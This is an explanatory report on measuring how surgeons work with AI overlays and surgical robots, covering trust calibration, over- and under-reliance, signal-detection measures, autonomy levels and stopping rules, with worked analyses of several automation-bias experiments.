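# Human-factors endpoints for surgical AI: trust calibration, cognitive load, interruptions and stopping rules

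## What human-factors endpoints measure in AI-assisted surgery

Surgical AI is software that interprets video, scans or other data from an operation and either advises the surgeon or controls part of a robot. Developers test it mostly on accuracy, meaning how often its output agrees with an expert's. Accuracy can serve as an endpoint, which is an outcome that researchers name before a study and measure to judge a system. Human-factors endpoints measure how people work with the system: whether surgeons rely on it only when it is right, how hard they have to think, how often and how badly it interrupts them, and whether it stops when its output is uncertain.

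### How an accurate system can still do harm

Gallbladder removal illustrates why accuracy is not enough. In the keyhole version, laparoscopic cholecystectomy, the surgeon works through small cuts and watches a camera picture on a screen. To free the gallbladder, the surgeon must clip and cut the cystic duct, which joins it to the common bile duct, the main channel from the liver to the gut. The classic mistake is to take the common bile duct for the cystic duct. Cosma, Molnar and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, put major bile duct injury at about 0.15–0.36% of operations, and at 0.4–1.5% on broader counts that include lesser injuries and leaks. These injuries may lead to sepsis, repeated operations and a higher risk of death.

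Way and colleagues analysed 252 bile duct injuries in 2003 and traced 97% primarily to a visual illusion, with the surgeon cutting competently but in the wrong place. *Iatrogenic Bile Duct Injury* reports that, in the same analysis, surgeons who noticed something irregular still did not correct themselves.

An overlay, an outline or coloured region that AI draws on the surgical video, seems like the right remedy when a surgeon misperceives the anatomy. Sonoda, Abe and colleagues (2026) built one at Keio University in Tokyo, described in *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety*. It colours the gallbladder's surface blue and an "alert zone" near the bile ducts green, which here signals caution. To score it, they divided the area that both the model and an expert had marked by the area that either had marked, so a perfect match scores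 1. The system scored about 0.70 for the alert zone and 0.73 for the gallbladder, whether or not the expert had helped to develop it. They excluded patients with moderate or severe inflammation and trained the model on frames free of blur and mist.

An overlay of this kind may colour part of the bile duct as gallbladder, and the surgeon may cut there. The overlay may also be right but not change what the surgeon does. In *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026) give the example of a surgeon who has already settled on a reading of the anatomy, dismisses a correct finding that contradicts it, and cuts the common bile duct.

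A correct warning can also come too late. If it appears once the scissors are closing, it is useless and may make the surgeon look away during the cut. Surgeons also cut and seal tissue with heat, which produces smoke that clouds the camera's view. Hashimoto and colleagues describe a hypothetical model with 98% accuracy that misses bleeding behind the smoke. If the display still looks normal, the surgeon may take the absence of a warning as a sign that nothing is wrong.

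High accuracy figures can hide all of this. Cosma and colleagues report on a detector for the common bile duct that reached 94.4% accuracy on 499 short video clips. Because 468 of the clips contained the duct, marking it in every clip would have given 93.8% accuracy. The detector wrongly marked a duct in 25 of the 31 clips that did not contain one.

### The basic terms

Trust is how strongly a surgeon believes the system will be right, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is whether the surgeon acts on the system's output, so researchers have to measure it by what the surgeon does. Trust and reliance can differ. For example, a surgeon may doubt an overlay but follow it anyway because the operation is running late.

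Trust calibration is the match between a surgeon's trust and the system's reliability in the case at hand. For example, an overlay might be right every time in healthy tissue but only half the time in inflamed tissue. If a surgeon does four healthy cases for every inflamed one, the overlay is right 90% of the time overall. A surgeon who gives it 90% trust in every operation matches its average reliability, but trusts it slightly too little in healthy cases and far too much in inflamed ones. Warner, Stucky and colleagues (2026), in *The Cognitive Transaction*, a research agenda for AI in anaesthesia, likewise call for matching trust to reliability case by case, rather than for trust in the abstract.

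Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alert, even when other available evidence contradicts it. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* points out that people also fail to act when no alert comes.

Cognitive load is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task uses. An overlay might lower it by making a duct easier to find, or raise it by giving the surgeon one more thing to check. An interruption is an event that makes the surgeon suspend the current task and attend to something else. A message that appears in the corner of the screen while the surgeon keeps dissecting is therefore not an interruption, though it may still add to cognitive load.

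A stopping rule makes a system halt, fall silent or hand over control during an operation when a set condition is met. For example, an overlay might hide its outline when smoke covers a given share of the picture. Statisticians also use the term for a rule that pauses or ends a clinical study, for instance after a certain number of injuries, but this report uses "trial halting rule" for that. A committee may take days to apply a trial halting rule, which protects future patients, while a stopping rule may have to work in a fraction of a second to protect the patient on the table.

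### Systems that advise and systems that act

An advising system, such as an overlay or an alert, can injure the patient only when someone acts on a wrong output. An acting system moves an instrument itself, so the surgeon relies on it by letting it continue and overrides it by stepping in before it does damage. Stopping an acting system is also more disruptive, because a robot that halts halfway through a cut leaves an instrument inside the patient and a task for someone to finish, whereas a surgeon who loses an overlay still has the ordinary picture.

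Researchers grade acting systems from 0 to 5 by level of autonomy, following a scheme that Yang and colleagues proposed in 2017. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) refined the scale and applied it to 49 robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023.

| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does | Example |
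|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | There is no robot | Plans and performs every action | Keyhole surgery with hand-held instruments |
| 1, robot assistance | Steadies, guides or limits the surgeon's movements | Controls every movement, continuously | da Vinci, which the surgeon drives from a console |
| 2, task autonomy | Carries out a preset action | Supplies the plan and starts the action | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a jet of water |
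| 3, conditional autonomy | Proposes plans for the individual patient and carries out the approved one | Chooses or revises the plan, then watches | TSolution One, which mills bone for knee and hip implants |
| 4, high autonomy | Selects the plan, carries it out and makes minor changes on the way | Approves the plan, supervises, steps in if asked | None among the 49; laser eye surgery on a looser reading |
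| 5, full autonomy | Plans and operates without approval or help | May watch and step in | None among the 49; the pacemaker by analogy |

Lee and colleagues placed 42 of the 49 robots at level 1, four at level 2 and three at level 3. Even this small range conflicts with the FDA's position. Since 2015 the agency has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" because, in its view, every cleared system needs the surgeon's direct and continuous control. That description is hard to apply to a robot that mills bone while the surgeon watches.

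Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, go much further. They put bone milling at level 4, along with laser eye surgery, in which the surgeon sets the parameters and the laser then cuts and reshapes the cornea in a programmed sequence. They call the pacemaker level 5 "in all but name" because it senses, decides and acts for years with no clinician involved. Both accounts agree that in bone milling the surgeon approves a plan, then supervises while the robot cuts. They grade it differently because Lee and colleagues look at who chooses the plan, whereas Gumbs and colleagues give most weight to whether the surgeon or the robot removes the tissue. Lee and colleagues' approach is more useful for human-factors work because it separates a surgeon who has weighed and revised a plan from one who has only approved it. The pacemaker fits poorly under either approach, since it is an implant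 and performs no operation.

Other versions of the scale number the lowest levels differently. *Clinical applications of artificial intelligence in robotic surgery* puts surgeon-driven robots such as da Vinci at level 0 and image guidance at level 1. "Level 1" can therefore mean a robot arm under full manual control or a coloured outline on a screen, so researchers who report a level have to specify which scale they used.

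Autonomy is also separate from AI. An overlay uses AI but cannot act. TSolution One acts on its own for long stretches, yet Lee and colleagues found no mention of machine learning in its FDA documents or marketing. Only two of the 49 robots had machine-learning features declared to the FDA.

The surgeon's work shifts from operating to supervising as the level rises. At level 1 surgeons make every movement and see at once what it does to the tissue. At level 2 they have to get the settings right beforehand. At level 3 they make the main decision before the first cut, when they review the proposed plan, and then watch a screen and a cutting tool for signs of trouble. At level 4 they supervise a machine that may signal for help when its uncertainty passes a safe limit, so the definition of the level includes a stopping rule. The surgeon, who may have been watching for an hour, must then operate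 in the conditions the robot could not handle. Supervising takes different skills from operating, and a study that records only the surgeon's technical performance will miss most of them.

### Where use stands in 2026

Most operating rooms are still near the bottom of this scale. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) describes today's surgical robots as under human control, with limited autonomy for single tasks. Its examples of more ambitious research machines include one that has joined intestine in pigs and another for gallbladder removal in pig organs outside the body. More than 50 robotic systems have FDA authorisation, according to *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The agency issued draft guidance on surgical robots in September 2026 (Kelly, 2026,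 *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*) and scheduled a public workshop on autonomous and remotely operated devices for 2 and 3 December (FDA, 2026, *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities*).

Systems that advise surgeons are beginning to reach patients. Eydis (2026), in *FDA clears Smith+Nephew's AI-powered arthroscopy platform*, reported the authorisation of TESSA, which turns a patient's MRI or CT scan into a 3D model and lays it over live video from inside a joint. *Real-time multicenter semantic segmentation for laparoscopic gastrectomy* describes 15 consecutive stomach operations with a live overlay. For gallbladder removal, Cosma and colleagues examined 39 reports on systems that recognise anatomy or assess safety. Twenty-four went no further than recorded video or internal testing, six reached the operating room, and one followed a system after deployment.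 None showed fewer bile duct injuries. Even if a system halved the injury rate from 0.3% to 0.15%, a trial would need more than 15,000 patients in each group to detect the change at conventional statistical settings. A practical reason to measure what surgeons do with the system is that a much smaller study can observe it.

Badaloni, Kuiper and colleagues (2026), in *Are we developing the right intraoperative AI assistance?*, surveyed 53 surgeons using still images from robotic operations on the oesophagus, with and without an AI overlay. Forty-two (79.2%) had never used AI during an operation, but 46 (86.8%) agreed that it could improve surgical performance, and 40 said they would be confident in relying on clinically validated tools. At least 29 of the 53 were therefore confident in relying on AI tools without any experience of using AI in surgery to calibrate their trust.

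The 53 surgeons surveyed wanted help with seeing more than help with deciding. On a scale of 1 to 5, they gave anatomy recognition 4.57 and risk detection 4.45, against 3.51 for decision guidance and 3.36 for software that recognises the current step of the operation. The sample is small. It is also probably keener than most surgeons, because recruitment began with participants in one course on minimally invasive surgery, who passed the survey on to colleagues. Only 12 usually operate with a robot, so the results mainly reflect what non-robotic surgeons thought of robotic footage. The survey used still images, so it could not measure how interruptions affect surgeons.

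### How the four endpoints act on one another

Trust affects how closely a surgeon watches. *The digital scalpel* describes how operators who trust a system enough become less able to notice its errors. A long run of correct outlines can therefore leave a surgeon less able to notice the first wrong one, which is why *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* names calibrated trust, rather than more trust, as the goal.

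Cognitive load also affects how surgeons rely on AI. Checking an AI-drawn outline against the tissue takes mental capacity, and a surgeon dealing with a bleed has little to spare, so they may accept or ignore the outline without checking whether it is right. Interruptions use up the same capacity because the surgeon has to recall where the dissection stopped. If most alerts are false, the surgeon also trusts them less and may dismiss one that matters.

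The stopping rule affects all of these endpoints. If it hides the overlay at the first wisp of smoke, the surgeon will seldom see an unreliable outline but will repeatedly lose reliable ones. This adds interruptions and may leave the surgeon unwilling to use the system. A more tolerant rule interrupts the operation less, but the surgeon comes to trust the overlay and checks it less, and is therefore less prepared when a wrong outline stays on the screen.

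## Measuring whether surgeons rely on AI when it is right and not when it is wrong

Ideally, surgeons act on an AI overlay when it is right and disregard it when it is wrong. To measure whether they do, researchers have to know which overlays were wrong, record what each surgeon did with them, and keep the results for right and wrong overlays separate. Asking surgeons to rate their trust in the system is much easier. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found that research on AI-assisted decisions has mostly used such ratings, and that they do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

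### Why a high trust score is not the goal

Suppose two surgeons both rate their trust in an overlay at 6 out of 7, but one compares every outline with the tissue and rejects most of the wrong ones, while the other follows whatever appears on the screen. Only the second is likely to cut a duct because the overlay marked it as gallbladder. A redesign that raised both scores to 7 might make the system more popular without making it safer. Surgeons should give a low trust score to an overlay that is often wrong.

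The best-known questionnaire is the Jian scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. It has 12 statements about an automated system, and people rate each from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five statements express distrust, for example that the system is deceptive, and seven express trust, for example that it is dependable. Researchers usually reverse the distrust ratings and average all 12. Some statements fit surgical AI poorly, such as the one about the system's integrity, which is hard to judge when the system's output is a coloured outline. A more serious problem is that people usually complete the scale once, after a whole session, so a surgeon who trusts the overlay in healthy tissue but not in inflamed tissue has to combine both views in each rating.

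A single question, such as "How much do you trust this outline?" on a scale of 1 to 7, takes a few seconds to answer, so researchers can ask it after every image and compare a surgeon's average rating for right outlines with the average for wrong ones. If those averages are 5.5 and 5.3, the surgeon's trust hardly changes with the quality of the outline. In their 2004 model of trust in automation, Lee and See used the term "resolution" for how finely a person's trust follows differences in what the system can do. However, one question gives a noisier measurement than 12, and asking it after every image may make surgeons more suspicious.

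Even careful ratings of reliance predict behaviour only loosely. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes a 2026 study of people who received AI advice along with explanations and the underlying evidence. The correlation between how far they said they relied on the AI and how often they followed its advice was 0.425, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. People who made more use of the evidence also tended to report less reliance. A surgeon who checks the tissue carefully may therefore have a lower trust score than one who does not.

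Better-calibrated beliefs may not change behaviour either. In *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) describe a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about how an advisory system worked helped people judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

Trust ratings can help explain behaviour that researchers have already measured. A surgeon who rejects many correct outlines and reports low trust probably doubts the system. If the same surgeon reports high trust, they may not have noticed the outlines, or may prefer to dissect elsewhere. These problems need different remedies, and neither the rating nor the behaviour alone would identify them.

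### Counting what surgeons do with right and wrong advice

The simplest behavioural measures are two shares, one for wrong advice and one for right advice:

$$\text{over-reliance} = \frac{\text{wrong overlays that surgeons accepted}}{\text{all wrong overlays}}$$

$$\text{under-reliance} = \frac{\text{right overlays that surgeons rejected}}{\text{all right overlays}}$$

Researchers need to report both over-reliance and under-reliance. A surgeon who rejects every overlay has zero over-reliance, which looks excellent on its own, but 100% under-reliance.

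Some common measures of reliance do not account for whether the advice was right. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the agreement fraction as the share of all decisions that match the system's, and the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the system's answer. Either fraction can rise because people follow more good advice or more bad advice. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance and found each fraction in eight.

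In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people difficult medical questions along with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Highlighting the individual words the model was uncertain about made people agree with it more often but did not reliably make their answers more accurate, so agreement alone can be misleading. Showing the uncertainty of each step in the model's reasoning instead led people to check less on the internet, although they agreed with the model no more than before. Checking is therefore worth recording separately from agreement. During an operation, a surgeon might check an outline by moving the camera, clearing more tissue or asking a colleague before cutting.

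Surgeons can selectively reject wrong advice only if something distinguishes it from right advice. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) separates random errors, which follow no pattern, from systematic ones, which a person might learn to recognise. If all errors were random, a person would do best to always follow a system that outperformed them on average and never follow one that did not. Judging case by case helps only when some errors are systematic. If an overlay fails mostly behind smoke or in inflamed tissue, for example, the surgeon has a chance to notice the pattern. If a study reports only how many overlays were wrong, and not what was wrong with them, readers cannot tell whether surgeons could have done better.

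For a robot that moves an instrument itself, over-reliance is the share of wrong movements that the surgeon fails to stop in time. Researchers have to set the time limit in advance, because a surgeon who stops the robot after the blade has reached a duct has still relied on it for too long.

### Separating the system's influence from the surgeon's own mistakes

A surgeon who accepts a wrong overlay may have been about to make the same mistake without it. The two shares above count that case as over-reliance, even though the overlay changed nothing. A surgeon who accepts a right overlay may also have known the answer already. Schemmer and colleagues address this by having people decide alone, showing them the advice, and then letting them revise their decision. The first decision, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight possible outcomes.

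| Surgeon alone | Overlay | Final decision | Under the simple shares | Under the relative measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Left out |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Left out |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Lowers relative AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Raises relative AI reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Lowers relative self-reliance |
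| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Raises relative self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Left out |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | Left out |

Schemmer and colleagues leave out the four outcomes in which the person and the system started on the same side, because nobody can tell from them whom the person relied on. The other four give two measures, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

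$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\sum \text{CAIR}}{\sum \text{CA}} \qquad\qquad \text{RSR} = \frac{\sum \text{CSR}}{\sum \text{IA}}$$

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) defines four counts. CA (correct advice) is the number of cases in which the person's first answer is wrong and the advice is right, and CAIR (correct AI reliance) is the number of those in which the person's final answer is right. IA (incorrect advice) is the number of cases in which the person's first answer is right and the advice is wrong, and CSR (correct self-reliance) is the number of those in which the person keeps the right answer. The ratios CAIR/CA and CSR/IA each run from 0 to 1, and a surgeon who always followed correct advice and rejected incorrect advice would score 1 on both.

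For example, suppose a surgeon judges 100 images alone and then judges each again with an AI overlay, and that 80 of the overlays are right and 20 are wrong. Among the 80 images with right overlays, the surgeon was initially right on 60 and wrong on 20, and corrects 12 of those 20 mistakes after seeing the overlay. RAIR is therefore 12/20, or 60%. Among the 20 images with wrong overlays, the surgeon was initially right on 10 and made the same mistake as the overlay on the other 10, which remain uncorrected. The surgeon keeps seven of the 10 right answers after seeing the overlay, so RSR is 7/10, or 70%.

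The surgeon accepted 13 of the 20 wrong overlays, an over-reliance rate of 65%. But the surgeon switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only three of those cases. These three are 3% of all the images, 15% of the wrong overlays, and 30% of the wrong overlays on which the surgeon had initially been right. Researchers could report any of these figures as the rate of automation bias, so a rate means little unless they state the denominator.

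Asking surgeons to decide alone before they see the AI's advice does not reflect the operating room, where the overlay is usually on the screen from the start and the surgeon never commits to an answer without it. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this two-step procedure and only four tested people who saw the advice from the outset (some did both). Asking for an answer first may also make reliance more appropriate, because it is a mild form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept advice. The same review lists cognitive forcing among the few methods that have had this effect, so RSR from a two-step experiment may be better than surgeons would achieve in practice.

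Researchers can avoid this by randomly assigning surgeons to see each image with or without the overlay. If 25% of surgeons choose a particular wrong place to cut without help and 60% choose it when an overlay suggests it, the overlay increases that error by 35 percentage points. This comparison measures the overlay's average effect without asking anyone to answer twice, but it cannot identify which surgeons the overlay swayed.

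### Signal detection: telling right from wrong, and leaning towards acceptance

Two surgeons can over-rely on AI to the same degree for different reasons. One cannot tell a wrong outline from a right one, while the other can but accepts even doubtful outlines because querying them takes time. Signal detection theory provides separate measures of how well a surgeon distinguishes right outlines from wrong ones and how readily the surgeon accepts an outline.

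The theory treats a right overlay as the signal, so accepting a right overlay is a hit and accepting a wrong one is a false alarm. It assumes that the surgeon forms an impression of how right each overlay looks. Right overlays look better on average, but the two groups overlap, so some wrong overlays look more convincing than some right ones. The surgeon accepts any overlay that looks better than a cut-off, called the criterion. *Referral Decision Making of General Practitioners* uses the same model for family doctors deciding whether to refer a patient who may have cancer, and notes that raising the criterion lowers both hits and false alarms. A surgeon who becomes stricter will therefore reject more right overlays as well as more wrong ones.

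Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the average impression of right overlays and the average impression of wrong ones, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, written *c*, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those averages. If *H* is the share of right overlays accepted and *F* the share of wrong overlays accepted, then:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

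Here *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A *d′* of 0 means that surgeons accept right and wrong overlays equally often. A negative *c* means that they lean towards accepting overlays, and a positive *c* towards rejecting them. With a *d′* of 2 and a *c* of 0, they would accept 84% of right overlays and 16% of wrong ones.

The formulas cannot be used when a surgeon accepts none or all of the overlays in a group, because z(0) and z(1) are infinite. *Interacting with fallible AI*, which applies signal detection to people receiving faulty AI classifications, avoids this by adding 0.5 to every count. A surgeon who accepted none of four wrong overlays then has a false-alarm rate of 0.5 out of 5, or 10%. This adjustment is large enough to make estimates for individual surgeons unreliable unless each surgeon sees many wrong overlays.

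Researchers also calculate *d′* for the clinical task itself, where the signal is a tumour or an injury rather than correct advice. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, 20 people searched images with and without computer prompts. They distinguished cancer from its absence best when the prompts were correct, less well with no prompts, and worst when the prompts were incorrect. Including images without prompts made it possible to see that incorrect prompts did harm, which a *d′* for accepting or rejecting advice cannot show because it does not measure how people perform alone.

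### The gallbladder experiment

The most direct test on surgeons comes from Morais, Godbole, Filicori and colleagues (*Surgical Endoscopy*, 2026). According to *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), a summary in the surgeons' newsletter STITCHES, 19 surgeons took part in a two-phase controlled experiment using 20 still frames from robotic gallbladder removals. Overlays on the frames suggested where to cut. They were mock-ups, so the researchers could deliberately include wrong suggestions.

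The surgeons accepted 43 of 71 wrong overlays (60.6%) and 76.9% of the right ones, and their overall accuracy was 65.4%. If overall accuracy means the share of overlays they correctly accepted or rejected, the only whole numbers that fit all three percentages are 123 of 160 right overlays accepted and 151 of 231 decisions correct. About 31% of the overlays they judged were therefore wrong. The 231 decisions are well below the 380 that 19 surgeons would make if each judged an overlay on all 20 frames.

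In signal detection terms, z(0.769) is about 0.74 and z(0.606) about 0.27, so:

$$d' \approx 0.74 - 0.27 = 0.47 \qquad\qquad c \approx -\tfrac{1}{2}(0.74 + 0.27) \approx -0.50$$

The surgeons could barely tell right overlays from wrong ones, and they tended to accept both. With the same sensitivity but no bias towards accepting, they would have accepted about 59% of the right overlays and 41% of the wrong ones. Greater caution alone would therefore have led them to reject about a third of the wrong overlays they accepted, but also almost a quarter of the right ones.

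The overall accuracy of 65.4% is hard to interpret because a surgeon who accepted every overlay would have scored higher than the surgeons who tried to judge them. That surgeon would have been right in 160 of 231 cases (69.3%), but would also have accepted all 71 wrong cuts. The fewer errors a system makes, the more a simple accuracy score favours people who never question it. Decision accuracy was still the most common measure in the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, appearing in 16 of the 22.

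Whether the surgeons leaned too far towards accepting depends on how often the overlay is wrong and how much each kind of mistake matters. Let *k* be how many times worse it is to accept a wrong overlay than to reject a right one. Under the same model, the best criterion is:

$$c_{\text{best}} = \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\!\left(k \times \frac{\text{share of overlays that are wrong}}{\text{share that are right}}\right)$$

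With the experiment's mix of overlays, a *c* of −0.50 is best when *k* is about 1.8. That *k* is far too low if accepting a wrong overlay means cutting the common bile duct and rejecting a right one only adds a minute of dissection. If *k* were 10, the best *c* would be about 3.2, and surgeons should reject almost everything, because overlays that are wrong three times in ten are of little use to someone who can hardly tell which ones are wrong. But if only 1% of overlays were wrong, a *c* of −0.50 would be best for a *k* of about 78, so a surgeon who leans towards accepting a highly reliable system's overlays may be quite reasonable.

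The estimates are also uncertain. If every decision were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 49% to 72% for the share of wrong overlays accepted and about 0.1 to 0.8 for *d′*. The real intervals are wider because each surgeon made several decisions and different surgeons judged the same frames. Pooling the surgeons may also understate their ability to tell right overlays from wrong ones. For example, if two surgeons each have a *d′* of 1, but one has a *c* of −1 and the other a *c* of +1, their combined decisions give a *d′* of only 0.62. The experiment was too small to estimate each surgeon's *d′* reliably, because it had fewer than four wrong overlays per surgeon on average.

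### What still frames and mock overlays can show

A still frame takes away most of the ways a surgeon would check a suggestion during an operation, such as pulling on the tissue, looking from another angle, or dissecting a little further. Surgeons may therefore accept wrong overlays that they would have rejected in the operating room. But real operations add pressures, such as bleeding, fatigue and delays, that could make surgeons rely on the overlay more. It is hard to say which of these differences matters more, so 60.6% should not be read as an estimate of what happens in practice, where the rate could be higher or lower.

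Mock overlays let researchers decide which suggestions are wrong and how often. This is an advantage because an overlay that errs 5% of the time would have to produce about 1,420 suggestions to yield 71 wrong ones. But the result depends on the errors the researchers chose. Surgeons would probably reject a line drawn straight across an obvious duct and accept one that strays a few millimetres from the ideal path. The *d′* of 0.47 therefore describes these surgeons with this set of errors, and a working model might make errors that are easier or harder to spot. Surgeons also rejected 23.1% of the right overlays, but some of those rejections may not have been mistakes, because the surgeon may have had another safe place to cut in mind.

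The high share of wrong overlays could also distort the result. Surgeons who see an obvious mistake early may become wary and accept fewer wrong overlays than they would after months with a system that rarely fails. If so, 60.6% underestimates how often they would accept wrong overlays in routine use. Over a series of frames, surgeons may also learn to recognize the errors the researchers introduced, which later trials should take into account in their design.

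The acceptance shares also do not show how many surgeons the overlay misled. Some of the 43 acceptances may have come from surgeons who would have cut in the wrong place without it, and those would not count as automation bias. STITCHES concludes that human review is not a reliable safety net and that developers should test AI guidance for automation bias before clinical use. The experiment supports both conclusions, although it does not establish how much of the error was automation bias. A surgeon who accepts a wrong cut has failed as a safety check, whether or not the overlay caused the mistake.

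### How the result compares with other evidence on automation bias

Radiologists have shown a similar weakness. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, includes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. They had to assign each mammogram to a standard category of suspicion for cancer. Of the 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong, almost the same proportion as in the gallbladder experiment.

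| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The two experiments used different measures, so the apparently much steeper fall among radiologists is not directly comparable with the surgeons' results. Dratsch and colleagues scored whether radiologists chose the correct category. With several categories to choose from, a radiologist could reject the AI's suggestion and still be wrong. The 80.2% error rate in the inexperienced group therefore does not show how often they followed the AI. Morais and colleagues recorded whether participants accepted the AI's suggestion. In both experiments, specialists did badly on the cases where they most needed to overrule the system, and in the mammography experiment even the most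 experienced readers were wrong on more than half of those cases.

Experiments that record people's unaided answers can better isolate the AI's influence. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, first independently and then with AI. The automation bias rate, which counted only cases where wrong advice overturned a correct initial judgment, was 7%. This is far below the surgeons' 60.6%, but their figure also includes mistakes that the person and the AI shared. AI assistance improved the pathologists' performance overall. Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger, which is a reason to be cautious about results from surgeons who judged still frames without a patient waiting.

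*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), which did not test a specialist medical task, found that people overrode wrong AI advice in about 40% of trials, with or without an explanation. The surgeons rejected 39.4% of wrong overlays. The tasks are too different for this similarity to mean much, but the comparison gives no sign that surgical training helped the surgeons reject wrong advice.

Surgeons can also rate an AI system's reasoning too favourably. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes an experiment by Leon and colleagues in which surgeons rated five language models' answers to 15 complex heart-surgery cases. After seeing expert answers, the surgeons changed 7.57% of their ratings from favourable to unfavourable and 2.59% the other way. Leon and colleagues concluded that the surgeons had accepted plausible but wrong reasoning too readily.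 This is weaker evidence of automation bias, because the surgeons might have rated a human colleague's answers just as favourably.

In the randomised study *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery*, surgeons watched recordings of bowel operations with or without an AI overlay and noted when they thought an injury had occurred. For one of the videos, the overlay group recognised the injury 6.7 percentage points more often, but the confidence interval ran from 7.4 points worse to 20.8 points better. Surgeons with Japan's certificate of keyhole surgical skill did worse with the overlay (70.4%) than without it (84.6%), although that difference could easily be due to chance. The overlay did not increase false reports of injury. According to the paper, a false alarm while watching a video may be good practice in an operation, where a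 surgeon who suspects an injury stops and looks.

Sánchez classes evidence from single studies and simulated reading experiments as a "signal", which suggests a hypothesis but doesn't establish how large or lasting the effect is. The review also includes a trial in which wrong advice misled physicians trained to use AI. Stronger evidence, from randomised trials in clinical practice, points to a benefit. In a Swedish screening trial of more than 105,000 women, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000. In a trial of 685 patients, it raised the share of colonoscopies that found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. AI can have a net benefit in these settings even if automation bias is present.

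That kind of gain may be smaller in gallbladder surgery, because surgeons seldom make the serious mistake an overlay is meant to prevent. If an overlay were wrong 2% of the time and surgeons accepted 60.6% of its errors, they would follow a wrong suggestion in about 1.2% of cases, at least three times the rate of major bile duct injury. Most wrong suggestions would not lead to a cut duct, and some surgeons would have made the same mistake unaided, but extra injuries in even a small fraction of those cases could cancel out the injuries the overlay prevents.

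## What changes surgeons' trust: confidence labels, explanations and experience

Surgeons who can barely tell a wrong overlay from a right one might do better if the display marked the uncertain ones. Developers can attach a confidence label to each overlay, or explain how the model works and why it produced a particular output. The benefit also depends on the surgeon's experience with the anatomy and with the system's earlier mistakes.

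### The pituitary trust experiment

*Calibrating trust in AI-assisted pituitary surgery* (Hudson, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested an enhanced display on clinicians with experience of operating on the pituitary, a gland at the base of the brain. Surgeons usually reach the gland through the nose with a thin camera, then open the sella, the pocket of bone that holds it. A carotid artery runs close to the sella on each side. If an AI outline of the sella is too wide, a surgeon who follows it could open the bone over an artery.

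The researchers randomly assigned 70 clinicians to a basic or an enhanced interface, and 64 finished (31 basic, 33 enhanced). Both interfaces outlined the sella on video from real operations. The enhanced one also labelled how reliable each outline was and came with an explanation of the model and of earlier publications. Working online, each clinician drew the sella on six clips, first alone and then with the AI outline available, and rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each drawing. The AI's outlines got worse with each clip except the last.

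| Clip | Median trust, basic | Median trust, enhanced | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI at its best | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0.521 |
| AI at its worst | 3.67 | 3.00 | 0.035 |
| Final clip | 4.33 | 3.67 | 0.019 |

Clinicians in both groups trusted the worst outline less than the best one, so even those without labels noticed the drop in quality. Median trust fell by 2.00 points with the enhanced interface and by 1.33 without it. Trust in the best outline was no lower with the enhanced interface, which suggests that the extra information did not simply make clinicians sceptical of everything.

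The effect is modest. The test statistics imply that a clinician with the basic interface would rate the worst outline higher than a clinician from the other group about 65% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Neither of the two lower p-values would be significant after a standard correction for three comparisons, so the result needs repeating.

The enhanced interface also combined several changes, and the experiment cannot show which of them mattered. The labels are the most likely cause, because they changed from clip to clip while the explanation stayed the same. But an explanation that describes where a model tends to fail could also help people recognise its failures.

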